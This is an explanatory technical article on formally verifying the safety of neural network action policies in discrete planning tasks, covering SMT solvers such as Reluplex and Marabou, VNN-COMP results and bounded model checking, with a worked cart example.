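# Safety verification of neural action policies in discrete planning

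## What does it mean for a learned policy to be safe?

Safety verification of neural action policies means proving that a trained neural network that chooses actions in a planning task never leads the system into a state its designers have forbidden. It is part of AI planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions over time, and takes most of its methods from formal verification, the field of proving properties of programs and circuits.

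An action policy is a function that maps each state of the task to one action. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions, which can take a long time, whereas a neural policy needs only one evaluation of the network per step. The network is usually trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards good outcomes and penalizes bad ones. The penalties make accidents rarer but do not rule them out. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) starts from the observation that learned policies are increasingly used in planning but come without any safety guarantee.

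Running a policy many times can miss accidents, because each run covers only one start state and one series of outcomes. If a policy fails in one run out of 10,000, a tester who watches 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that small errors can build up over a long execution, so that the violation appears only late, perhaps after the tester has stopped watching. Statistical model checking makes the sampling more rigorous by attaching an error estimate to the result, but as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, the result is still statistical evidence. The method also assumes that the probability of each outcome is known. A proof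 of safety has to cover every start state and every possible outcome, including outcomes that have never been observed.

### States, labels and operators

A proof of safety requires an exact description of the task. Most of this literature uses the setting from *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann. A state assigns each of finitely many variables an integer within fixed bounds, so the number of states is finite, though it may be enormous.

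A policy chooses an action *label*, such as "left". An *operator* (g, l, u) is a rule with label l that specifies when and how the state changes. The guard g is a linear constraint on the variables, such as x ≥ 1, or a Boolean combination of such constraints. The update u sets some variables to linear expressions over the old values, such as x := x − 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. If a state s satisfies the guard, applying the operator produces a successor state s′, and the triple (s, l, s′) is a transition.

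Several operators may share a label. If their guards hold in different states, the label's effect depends on the state. In the 8-puzzle, where eight tiles slide on a three-by-three board, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann use only the labels left, right, up and down, and the guards determine which tile moves. They chose these labels because training with one action per combination of tile and position often produced networks that picked actions that could not be executed. If two operators with the same label have guards that hold in the *same* state, the label has more than one possible outcome there and is non-deterministic. For example, a move may succeed or fail, and the model does not determine which.

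The verification also ignores how likely each outcome is. In the benchmarks used in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann), moving a block or a tile fails with some probability during training, but the verification keeps only the list of possible outcomes. This amounts to a worst-case analysis. Schmalz and Jain compare it to a game in which an opponent picks the outcome after every action and wins if a forbidden state is reached. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) also describes an adversary, but it includes probabilities as well.

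Requiring safety in the worst case can be too strict to be useful. Racetrack is a grid game in which a car must avoid the walls, and in its usual "slippery road" version any steering action may fail. In the worst case they all fail, and the car crashes whatever the policy does. Vinzent and colleagues therefore turned slipping off in their experiments, so their Racetrack results apply only to the version in which steering actions never fail.

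### The policy and the safety property

The policies in question are feed-forward networks with one input for each state variable and one output for each label. In between lie hidden layers, whose neurons each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). The label with the highest output wins. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, write this as

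π(s) = argmax over l of π_l(s),

where π_l(s) is the output for label l when the network reads state s. Such a policy has no memory and makes no random choices: the same state always gets the same label. Any uncertainty about what happens next comes from the operators.

Fixing a policy π leaves only the transitions (s, l, s′) for which π(s) = l. The resulting *policy-restricted state space* still contains every state, but many of them may no longer be reachable.

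A safety property consists of two constraints on the variables. The start condition φ₀ describes the states where an execution may begin, and the unsafety condition φᵤ describes the states that must never occur. The policy is unsafe if there is a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ in the policy-restricted state space such that s₀ satisfies φ₀ and sₙ satisfies φᵤ. Otherwise it is safe, which means that it avoids unsafe states from every start state and under every possible series of outcomes.

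The definition sets no limit on n, so a safe policy must stay safe for unlimited time. A shortest unsafe path never visits the same state twice, so it cannot have more steps than there are states. In principle, this bounds the length of the paths that need checking, but the bound has little practical use when there are too many states to enumerate.

Schmalz and Jain express the same idea by giving each state a value. A forbidden state has value 1, and any other state takes the largest value among its possible successors under the policy. All other states start at 0, and the rule is applied until no value changes. The policy is safe from exactly those states whose value is still 0. The maximum represents the opponent's choice of successor; an analysis with probabilities would use a weighted average instead.

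Under this definition, a policy can be safe without ever achieving its goal. If it picks an action it cannot execute, it stops, and stopping counts as safe.

### A small example

Consider a cart on a short track. Its position x is an integer from 0 to 3, and a load flag y is 0 or 1 and never changes, so there are eight states. Two labels exist, "forward" and "back", with three operators between them:

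- forward, guard x ≥ 1, update x := x − 1;
- forward, guard x ≥ 1, x stays as it is (the move has failed);
- back, guard x ≤ 2, update x := x + 1.

The unsafety condition is x ≤ 0, the end of the track. The start condition is x ≥ 1 and y = 0. The network has an output ReLU(x + y − 1) for forward and an output ReLU(2 − x − y) for back, so that forward wins when x + y ≥ 2 and back wins otherwise. There are no ties. Writing states as pairs (x, y), one can list everything the policy does:

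| State | Forward output | Back output | Chosen label | Possible successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | back | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | back | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | forward | (1, 0), (2, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 0 | forward | (2, 0), (3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | back | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | forward | (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | forward | (1, 1), (2, 1) |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 0 | forward | (2, 1), (3, 1) |

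Execution may begin in (1, 0), (2, 0) or (3, 0). From (3, 0) the cart moves to (2, 0) or, if the forward move fails, stays put. From (2, 0) it likewise moves to (1, 0) or stays put. In (1, 0) the policy picks back, and the cart returns to (2, 0). Every successor of these three states is one of the three, so no execution ever leaves them and the policy is safe.

The system is not safe without the policy, because the guard of forward holds in (1, 0) and a single forward move takes the cart to (0, 0). It is safe under the policy only because the network selects a different action in that state. Safety also depends on the start condition, so a policy is safe only with respect to a particular pair of conditions. Without the requirement y = 0, an execution may begin in (1, 1), where the policy picks forward and the cart can reach (0, 1).

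The example also shows why checking decisions one at a time is not enough. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini distinguish step-wise verification, which checks whether a network can pick a bad action on some set of inputs, from multi-step verification, which checks where whole executions can lead. Nearly all the formal tools in their comparison are step-wise. A step-wise tool checking the rule "never pick forward at x = 1" would correctly report a violation at (1, 1), but no execution from the start condition reaches that state. Which inputs matter depends on which states are reachable, and that depends on all the other decisions.

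### Sound, complete, and about a model

A verification method is *sound* if its answer "safe" is always true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that never answers "safe" is sound. A method is *complete* if it always finishes with either a correct "safe" or a real unsafe path. Vinzent and colleagues prove in *Neural Policy Safety Verification* that their method is complete in this sense. A complete method may still take too long to finish in practice. With a limit of 12 hours per run, the best version of their method left 7 of 27 benchmark policies undecided.

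Many sound methods use *over-approximation*, which replaces the system with a simpler one that can do everything the original can do, and possibly more. If the simpler system has no path to an unsafe state, neither does the original. But an unsafe path in the simpler system may be a false alarm, because it may use one of the extra behaviours. Suppose we simplify the cart by ignoring y. At x = 1 the network picks back if y = 0 and forward if y = 1, so the simplified system must allow both, and it therefore contains a path from x = 1 to x = 0 that is a false alarm. Abstraction, the main technique for such policies, combines this kind of over-approximation with ways of refining it when it is too coarse. Running the policy has the opposite limitation. Any accident found in a run is real, because the modelled system can actually behave that way, but the runs leave out some behaviours, so finding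 no accident doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

Every such proof is about the model, not the world it describes. These methods need the network's weights and a formal model of the task, which Mazouni and colleagues list as a limit on where they can be applied. More generally, Marzari and colleagues state that multi-step verification requires knowing how the environment behaves or having a conservative approximation of it. Suppose the real cart sometimes rolls two positions on a forward move. It starts at x = 2 with no load, the policy picks forward, and the cart runs off the track to x = 0. The proof above is still correct for the model, but the model leaves out the double move. Adding that move as a fourth operator makes the same policy unsafe in the model too. For a safety proof to hold in the world, the model must allow everything that can happen there. It can safely allow more, though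 this causes some false alarms.

### Two sources of difficulty

For the cart, a table with eight rows is enough to show whether the policy is safe. In principle, the same procedure works for any policy in this setting, by listing the start states, following every outcome, and stopping when no new states appear. Vinzent and colleagues implemented it as a baseline. It verified each policy in less than a second on Racetrack, which has few states, but ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory on every other benchmark.

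The number of states multiplies with each variable, which verification researchers call the state explosion. Ten variables with ten values each already give ten billion combinations. In the 8-puzzle benchmark, a failed move raises the cost of moving that tile, and the state has to record these costs along with the positions, so one arrangement of the tiles corresponds to many states. The state explosion was a problem for program verification long before anyone trained a policy, and the policy can relieve it somewhat. For example, the cart has 18 transitions, of which the policy keeps 13, and only 5 of these are reachable from the start condition.

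The second difficulty is the network. Evaluating it on a single state is quick and exact, but a method that cannot go through the states one by one has to reason about large sets of them at once. It has to determine whether *some* state in the set makes the network pick forward, and evaluating the network on a few members does not settle that. Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, and which it does can differ between states in the set. The largest policies in the experiments of Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which is tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, but 128 such neurons allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. Most of these combinations never occur, but finding out which ones do is hard. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable on all networks as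 they grow.

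## What can an SMT solver decide about a single network decision?

The smallest question in a safety proof is whether a given set of states contains one where the network selects a given label. A single proof may require answering this question many times, for different sets and labels. Whenever the answer is no, the proof can omit every transition with that label that starts in that set.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can answer such questions. It takes a logical formula over numbers and either returns values that make the formula true (SAT) or reports that there are none (UNSAT).

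### From a network to a formula

Most of a network translates directly, because a weighted sum is a linear equation. The ReLU function is the exception. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore give every ReLU neuron two variables, one for the value that enters the function and one for the value that leaves it. The network of the cart then becomes

- f_in = x + y − 1 and f = ReLU(f_in), the output for forward;
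- b_in = 2 − x − y and b = ReLU(b_in), the output for back.

Suppose we want to know whether the policy can choose forward in at least one of the states where the cart may start, which are those with 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and y = 0. The query consists of the equations above, these limits on x and y, and the constraint f ≥ b.

In the formula, a ReLU neuron with input f_in and output f has two cases, both linear. The neuron is active if f_in ≥ 0 and f = f_in, and inactive if f_in ≤ 0 and f = 0. Fixing the case of every neuron leaves only linear constraints, which standard methods solve quickly, but there may be far too many combinations of cases to try them all.

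Bounds on the inputs often settle some of the cases in advance. Here f_in lies between 0 and 2, so the forward neuron is active and f = x − 1. But b_in lies between −1 and 1, so the back neuron could be in either case, and the solver can split the query in two:

- Active, which means x ≤ 2. Then b = 2 − x, and f ≥ b becomes x − 1 ≥ 2 − x. The solutions are 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 2.
- Inactive, which means x ≥ 2. Then b = 0, and every x from 2 to 3 is a solution.

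So the policy can select forward. However, a solver that treats x as a real number might return x = 1.7, which is not a possible state of the cart. The SAT answer is still correct here because the integers 2 and 3 are also solutions. In other queries, the only solutions are non-integers, so SAT is a false alarm. An UNSAT answer always holds for the integers, because every integer is also a real number.

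### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such queries is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed solution can be checked by running the network once on its input values. To show that it is also NP-hard, they translated 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem about true-or-false variables, into a network.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes all the clauses true at once. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron is enough to evaluate a clause:

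y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The ReLU outputs 1 if all three entries are 0 and outputs 0 otherwise, so y is 1 exactly when at least one entry is 1. A negated variable enters as 1 − q. The last neuron sums the outputs of the n clauses, so the formula has a solution exactly when this sum can reach n. A method that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore be fast on 3-SAT too.

The construction assumes that every input is 0 or 1. State variables in a planning task can have exactly that range, so the hardness result applies directly to action policies. For real-valued inputs between 0 and 1, the network needs an extra part that rejects the values in between. The extended version of the paper uses ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and requires the output to be between 0 and ε. This does not work as printed, because the output at x = 0.5 is 0, which passes the test. The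 theorem still holds, because the expression can be replaced with x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive between them. Requiring this expression to be 0 leaves only the two intended values.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It leaves room for methods that are quick on many of the networks people actually train.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex is short for "ReLU with simplex". The simplex method solves systems of linear constraints. It keeps a value for every variable. If a value is out of bounds, it moves the value back inside and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. It stops when all values are within bounds, or when some variable is out of bounds and no other variable can be adjusted to correct it. Reluplex extends this method to ReLU neurons by letting a neuron's input and output variables temporarily violate the ReLU relation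 and repairing them with the same kind of step.

A simplified run on the cart query starts at x = 1, where f = 0 and b = 1, so f ≥ b fails. The solver raises f to 1. Now f doesn't match f_in, which is still 0, so the solver raises f_in to 1, which moves x to 2 and b_in to 0. Now b = 1 doesn't match b_in, so the solver sets b to 0. All the constraints then hold, and the solver returns x = 2 without having had to choose a case for the back neuron.

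Reluplex splits on a neuron only if its ReLU constraint is still violated after repeated repairs, and Katz and colleagues set the limit at five. The algorithm also keeps tightening the bounds on all variables, and one split often narrows them enough to determine whether other neurons are active or inactive. In their experiments, splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest.

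Their test case was a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. On eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex found all eight solutions, the slowest in 93 seconds. The general SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 found none, Yices and MathSAT found two each, and the optimization program Gurobi found three. The comparison covers only two networks, and because all eight queries had solutions, it doesn't show how the solvers compare when the right answer is UNSAT. Times for proofs that no solution exists are available only for Reluplex. It proved one property for 41 networks, taking about 2.7 hours per network on average and 1.5 million splits in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

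Katz and colleagues attribute the general solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLU and their use of exact fractions, which makes calculation slow. For planning, though, a general solver such as Z3 has advantages over Reluplex, because it can handle integer variables and its arithmetic has no rounding error. Vinzent and colleagues therefore use both kinds of solver. They first run a real-valued version of the query through Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. If Marabou returns UNSAT, the exact query is unnecessary. If it returns SAT, they give Z3 the exact query, with an if-then-else expression for every neuron. Marabou's bounds show which of these expressions can have only one outcome, so Z3 has fewer cases to consider. They report that without such shortcuts, exact queries made their verification method infeasible in practice.

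### Inside Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but its developers have since replaced much of the original algorithm. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current design.

The solver takes as input a set of variables with bounds, linear equations and inequalities over them, and non-linear constraints such as ReLU. Early versions supported only ReLU and maximum as non-linear constraints, but version 2.0 supports more than ten kinds. The linear constraints may involve any of the variables, including those of hidden neurons. "Forward wins" is easy to write as linear constraints even if there are many labels, because it only requires the forward output to be at least as large as each of the others. "Forward loses" is harder because it is a disjunction, requiring at least one rival output to be larger. A disjunction of linear constraints is a choice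 between cases, just like a ReLU, so a solver that splits on cases can treat both the same way. Alternatively, one can run a separate query for each rival.

A preprocessor then simplifies the query. For the back neuron, it would introduce a new variable a = b − b_in with a ≥ 0. The active case is then the bound a ≤ 0, and the inactive case is the bound b ≤ 0. A split therefore only changes a bound, so the solver doesn't have to add an equation and rebuild its table of equations. According to Wu and colleagues, this change cut the running time of the simplex part by more than half. The preprocessor also passes bounds back and forth between constraints until some ReLUs become linear equations.

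The next component works through the network layer by layer. Its simplest technique computes an interval for each neuron, but intervals ignore how the neurons' values are related. In the cart's network, the intervals are 0 to 2 for output f and 0 to 1 for output b, so they don't rule out both outputs being 0 at once. Symbolic propagation also keeps formulas in terms of the inputs. This gives f = x − 1 and b ≥ 2 − x, the latter because a ReLU never outputs less than its input. So f + b is at least 1, and the outputs cannot both be 0. By default, Marabou uses a refined form of symbolic propagation called DeepPoly or CROWN, and repeats it after every split.

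If the bounds don't settle the query, Marabou starts a search. At each stage, it replaces every undecided ReLU with a looser set of linear constraints and solves the resulting linear problem. In the loosened cart query, for example, b may be 0.5 at x = 2, although the real network outputs 0 there. Marabou adds up such errors and tries to reduce the total to zero, a procedure called DeepSoI. If the total reaches zero, the values are a real solution. Otherwise, Marabou splits on the neuron that seems to affect the total most and tries again. DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex repair steps as the default because it was consistently faster in the developers' tests.

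Marabou can also divide the work among several processors. For networks with at most ten inputs, its default is to split the input ranges into smaller pieces, which suits planning tasks with few state variables.

Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Typical peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. They listed support for graphics processors (GPUs) and a way to reuse work between similar queries among their next steps. Reusing work would be especially useful for policy verification, where the network stays the same and only the set of states and the label change.

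### Bound propagation and the yearly competition

Most of today's fastest tools rely on bounds even more heavily than Marabou does. The best known is α,β-CROWN. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and combines these lines into a linear bound on the outputs. For the back neuron, any line α(2 − x) with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below the true output. Setting α = 0 gives only f + b ≥ x − 1, which allows a sum of 0 at x = 1, but setting α = 1 gives f + b ≥ 1, which proves that both outputs cannot be 0 at once. The tool searches for good values of α. If the bound is still too weak, it splits on neurons or input ranges and computes new bounds for each part. A GPU can do these calculations quickly.

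The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares such tools every year on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen tools and 3,373 queries in the main track. The top six are listed below, with their places from the previous year taken from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025).

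| Tool | Place 2026 | Place 2025 | Queries solved 2026 | Wrong answer or missing counterexample 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | did not enter | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 4 | 1,776 | 1 |

Marabou did not enter in either year, so the recent competitions don't show how it compares with the current leaders. Wu and colleagues report that in 2023 it came second overall and first among the tools that run without a GPU.

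The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. ACAS Xu, with about 13,000 parameters, is now one of the smaller ones, and each of its queries has a time limit of 116 seconds. An action policy with ten state variables, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four labels has only about 5,000 parameters, which might suggest that verifying single decisions is no longer a problem.

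However, difficulty depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. Many of the large networks classify images, and the query covers only tiny changes to one image, so the bounds settle many neurons at once. A query about a policy may cover a large part of the state space. In the competition's one benchmark of this sort, cersyve, the input region is the whole state space of a control system, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Image networks can be hard too. α,β-CROWN failed to answer 2,994 of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds each when Kaulen tested it on six networks trained to be easier to verify.

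In planning, queries often describe the set of states with constraints that relate one variable to another, such as x ≤ y. Until 2026 the competition's standard format could not express such linear constraints, whereas Marabou has long accepted them. Version 2.0 of the format removes this restriction, and all main-track benchmarks are now available in it. This should make it easier to try the faster tools on policies, if their algorithms support such constraints.

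### What the answer leaves open

The network can choose the forward action in the cart's start region, but this choice alone does no harm. The query is step-wise in the sense of Marzari and colleagues, so it does not determine where the action leads.

Adding the operator to the query lets the solver check where a decision leads. Let x′ be the position after a successful forward move, so x′ = x − 1. In the start region, the policy cannot select forward and reach x′ ≤ 0, because it selects forward only if x ≥ 1.5, while x′ ≤ 0 requires x ≤ 1. Likewise, it cannot select back and reach a position of 4 or more, because it selects back only if x ≤ 1.5. A failed forward move leaves the cart where it is. Therefore, no decision leads out of the region 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, y = 0. This region contains every start state and no unsafe state, so the two single-step queries prove that the policy is safe for unlimited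 time.

Such queries need careful wording. The conditions x′ ≤ 0 and x′ < 1 are equivalent over the integers, but over the real numbers x′ < 1 allows the spurious solution x = 1.7, x′ = 0.7, which would make the proof fail needlessly.

This proof works only because we started with a region that the policy never leaves. If we drop the condition y = 0 from the region, the solver returns the unreachable state (1, 1), and the proof fails. For a realistic task, finding a suitable region takes most of the effort. Verification methods either construct such a region from abstract states or put one copy of the network per time step into a single query.

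### When the solver is wrong

Reluplex is sound and complete as an algorithm, but its implementation uses rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps and restored the table of equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They say this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

When a policy acts on integer states, a wrong SAT answer is easy to catch by running the network on the state that the solver returns. A wrong UNSAT answer cannot be checked this way because the solver returns no state. If the verification method relies on that answer to discard a transition that the policy takes, it may produce a false proof of safety.

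Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult queries. The competition includes two benchmarks to address this. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, using neurons modelled on those in the Reluplex paper. SoundnessBench contains queries with hidden solutions that ordinary search methods tend to miss. The last column of the table above shows that even leading tools have problems. It counts missing counterexamples together with wrong answers, so NeuralSAT's 94 cases are not necessarily 94 false proofs. Agate, which finished last, had 955 such cases, and its developer traced some of them to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

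Even a solver without errors analyzes a network with exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Single-precision numbers, a common format for trained networks, carry 24 binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. If one neuron adds 16,777,216 to x and the next subtracts it, the exact result is x, but for x = 1 the computer returns 0. Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but someone who wanted to get a bad policy past a verifier could insert them. Ordinary rounding errors matter when two outputs are almost equal. Two programs that run the same network can also produce different results, because they may add the numbers in a different order.

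VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the original constraints exactly, and a fixed version of one program computes the outputs. If the outputs are off by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that returned UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the fixed program rounds its numbers too.

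Ties between outputs raise a related problem. The example encoding by Vinzent and colleagues requires the chosen label's output to be *strictly* larger than the others. If two outputs tie for largest in some state, neither label meets this requirement, but the running policy still picks one of them, so the verification would miss that transition. Replacing > with ≥ allows both labels, which may cause a false alarm but cannot hide unsafe behavior.

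The same idea offers some protection against rounding. One can replace f ≥ b with f ≥ b − δ, where δ is larger than any rounding error the network can produce. An UNSAT answer then also holds for the running network. The cart's policy passes this relaxed check easily, since its two outputs differ by at least 1 in every state. A policy with closer decisions would cause more false alarms, and choosing δ first requires a bound on the rounding error.

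### Proofs that another program can check

A more thorough safeguard against solver errors is to have the solver supply a proof with each UNSAT answer and to check that proof with a much simpler program. Marabou has an optional mode for this, based on a version of Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction.

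For example, in the query about forward and x′ ≤ 0, the constraints f = x − 1, b ≥ 2 − x and f ≥ b imply 2x ≥ 3. The constraints x′ = x − 1 and x′ ≤ 0 imply x ≤ 1, which doubles to 2x ≤ 2. Together, these results imply 3 ≤ 2, a contradiction. The checker only has to multiply and add, although the solver may have needed a long search to find the right multipliers.

When the solver has split the query into cases, the proof is a tree. Each branch represents one case, and each leaf holds the multipliers that refute the remaining linear constraints. Bounds that the solver derived from ReLUs need their own justifications. The checker goes through the whole tree.

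Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 queries on the ACAS Xu networks. Its own checker confirmed over 99.99 per cent of the more than 1.46 million branch ends in these proofs, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest. Wu and colleagues describe the extra running time as mild but give no figure in their main text. In 2024, proof mode supported only some of Marabou's features, not including parallel solving, so a user who wants proofs may have to accept slower solving. The checker itself could also contain bugs, and a version that uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct was still under development.

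Other groups have also worked on proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on abstraction-based proofs by Elboher and colleagues and a 2026 paper on generating and checking proofs by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who also develop NeuralSAT. The competition does not yet require proofs for UNSAT answers, but Ladner and colleagues name this requirement as a long-term goal. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, strengthens the case for it. Its developers built the tool in two months with an AI coding assistant, and although the table shows no errors for it, that result on one set of benchmarks is weaker evidence than a proof that anyone can check.

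A checked proof shows only that the formula is unsatisfiable, and the formula may encode an operator incorrectly or describe a different network file from the one in use. Even if every UNSAT answer comes with a proof, a margin such as δ is still needed to account for rounding in the running network.

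## Can a sequence of decisions be verified by unrolling it?

The two queries that proved the cart safe relied on a region that the policy never leaves, which was easy to guess in such a small example. When nobody knows such a region, the obvious alternative is to follow the policy from its start states. A program can follow individual states, or it can *unroll* the policy, which means writing several steps into one formula and having a solver search for an unsafe path.

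### Listing every reachable state

Explicit enumeration follows individual states, as we did for the cart. The baseline by Vinzent and colleagues uses Z3 to find the start states and skips states it has already visited.

This method evaluates the network only once per state, so large networks are hardly a problem, but the baseline ran out of memory on every task except Racetrack because there were too many states. This can happen even with few start states. The task of stacking six blocks has only 202, compared with 1,000 for Racetrack, but its states also record move costs, so the same arrangement of blocks appears in many different states. In Transport, where a truck has to take 15 packages across a bridge without overloading it, the start condition alone allows more than 11.7 million states. Probabilistic model checkers face the same limit if they store states one by one.

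### Writing L steps into one formula

Bounded model checking (BMC) searches for an unsafe path of a fixed length L without listing states. Let Step(s, s′) be true if some operator (g, l, u) has a guard that holds in s, a label that the policy chooses in s, and an update that turns s into s′. The formula for length L is then

φ₀(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(s_{L−1}, s_L) ∧ φᵤ(s_L).

Each state sᵢ has its own variables. Each Step also contains a full copy of the network, because the chosen label depends on all the neurons. The weights are the same in every copy, but a neuron that is active at one step may be inactive at the next, so the copies cannot share their neuron variables.

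Suppose the cart may start with or without a load, so the start condition is only x ≥ 1. For L = 0 the formula has no solution, since x ≥ 1 contradicts x ≤ 0. For L = 1 the solver finds the path from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which is a real accident. If we restore the condition y = 0, the answer is UNSAT for every L, but each answer rules out unsafe paths of only one length. For the cart we could stop after L = 7, because there are eight states and a shortest unsafe path never visits a state twice. The 8-puzzle has 362,880 tile arrangements even if we ignore the move costs, so this stopping rule is impractical there.

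*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak et al., 2021) uses a variant in which any state along the path may be the bad one. A single query then also covers all shorter paths, provided every state has a successor. An action policy can violate this assumption by choosing an action it cannot execute. If it reaches an unsafe state after two steps and gets stuck there, a query for five-step paths misses that path. Checking path lengths in order, starting from 0, avoids this problem.

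The same paper gives a simple estimate of the computation required. If one decision by a network with n neurons involves up to 2ⁿ combinations, then t decisions involve up to 2^(t·n). With two hidden layers of 64 neurons, seven steps involve 896 neurons. Non-determinism adds to this because two possible outcomes per step allow up to 2^L series of outcomes over L steps from each start state, and the solver has to rule out all of them.

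Bounds also become less useful with every step. The start condition limits the first copy's inputs to 1 ≤ x ≤ 3. Either label is possible in that range, so a solver that works only with intervals has to allow for a forward move from x = 1 and computes 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 after one step. This range includes the unsafe position, although no execution reaches it, and the solver has to split the query into cases to exclude it. The next copy of the network also starts from a wider range of inputs, so the bounds settle fewer of its neurons in advance.

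### Mixed-integer encodings

Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues unrolled neural policies early on, in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018). They express the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables have to be integers. In the standard encoding, each undecided ReLU neuron gets a variable δ that is either 0 or 1. For the cart's back neuron, whose input b_in lies between −1 and 1 in the start region, the constraints are

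b ≥ 0, b ≥ b_in, b ≤ δ, b ≤ b_in + 1 − δ.

Setting δ = 1 forces b = b_in, and setting δ = 0 forces b = 0. The encoding suits planning because the state variables can also be restricted to integers, which prevents false alarms caused by impossible values such as x = 1.7.

The 2018 work assumes that the next state is given by a linear equation that the network influences. According to Vinzent and colleagues, the work's main method handles only paths of bounded length, but the work also proposes a fixed-point formulation as a step towards paths of unlimited length. A fixed point here is a set of states whose successors all lie inside the set, like the region we used for the cart.

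The group's 2019 tool, RNSVerify, handles recurrent networks, whose output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. It unrolls the network's memory into an ordinary feed-forward network. One version supplies all the inputs at the first layer, and another supplies each input only where the network needs it. According to Mazouni and colleagues, the second version was consistently better because it needs fewer variables and constraints, but the experiments still showed problems with scaling. The environment has to be linear or approximated by a linear model. A 2022 journal paper by Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues extended the approach to non-deterministic environments. A mixed-integer program can represent such an environment by letting the solver choose each step's outcome, just as it chooses δ.

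### How far BMC gets on planning tasks

Vinzent and colleagues loosely followed this work when they built a BMC baseline for their own benchmarks. The baseline starts with short paths and adds one step at a time. It continues after finding an unsafe path, to measure how far it can get. The table gives the results for policies with 16, 32 and 64 neurons in each of two hidden layers, in that order. Cost-aware policies, unlike cost-ignoring ones, take move costs into account.

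| Task | Longest path length checked in 12 hours | Steps in shortest unsafe path | Seconds to find it (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 12 / 11 / 7 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 37 / 40 / 317 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 6 / 5 / 4 | none found | – |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 5 / 5 / 4 | none found | – |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring | 7 / 3 / 0 | 2 / none found / none found | 73 / – / – |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 3 / 3 / 0 | none found | – |
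| Transport | 2 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 / none found | 57 / 20,548 / – |

BMC found some short unsafe paths, but outside Racetrack it never got past seven steps. On Racetrack, where it did best, enumeration was much faster. The zeros mean that 12 hours were not enough to settle even single-step paths, so the number of steps was not the main obstacle for the largest policies.

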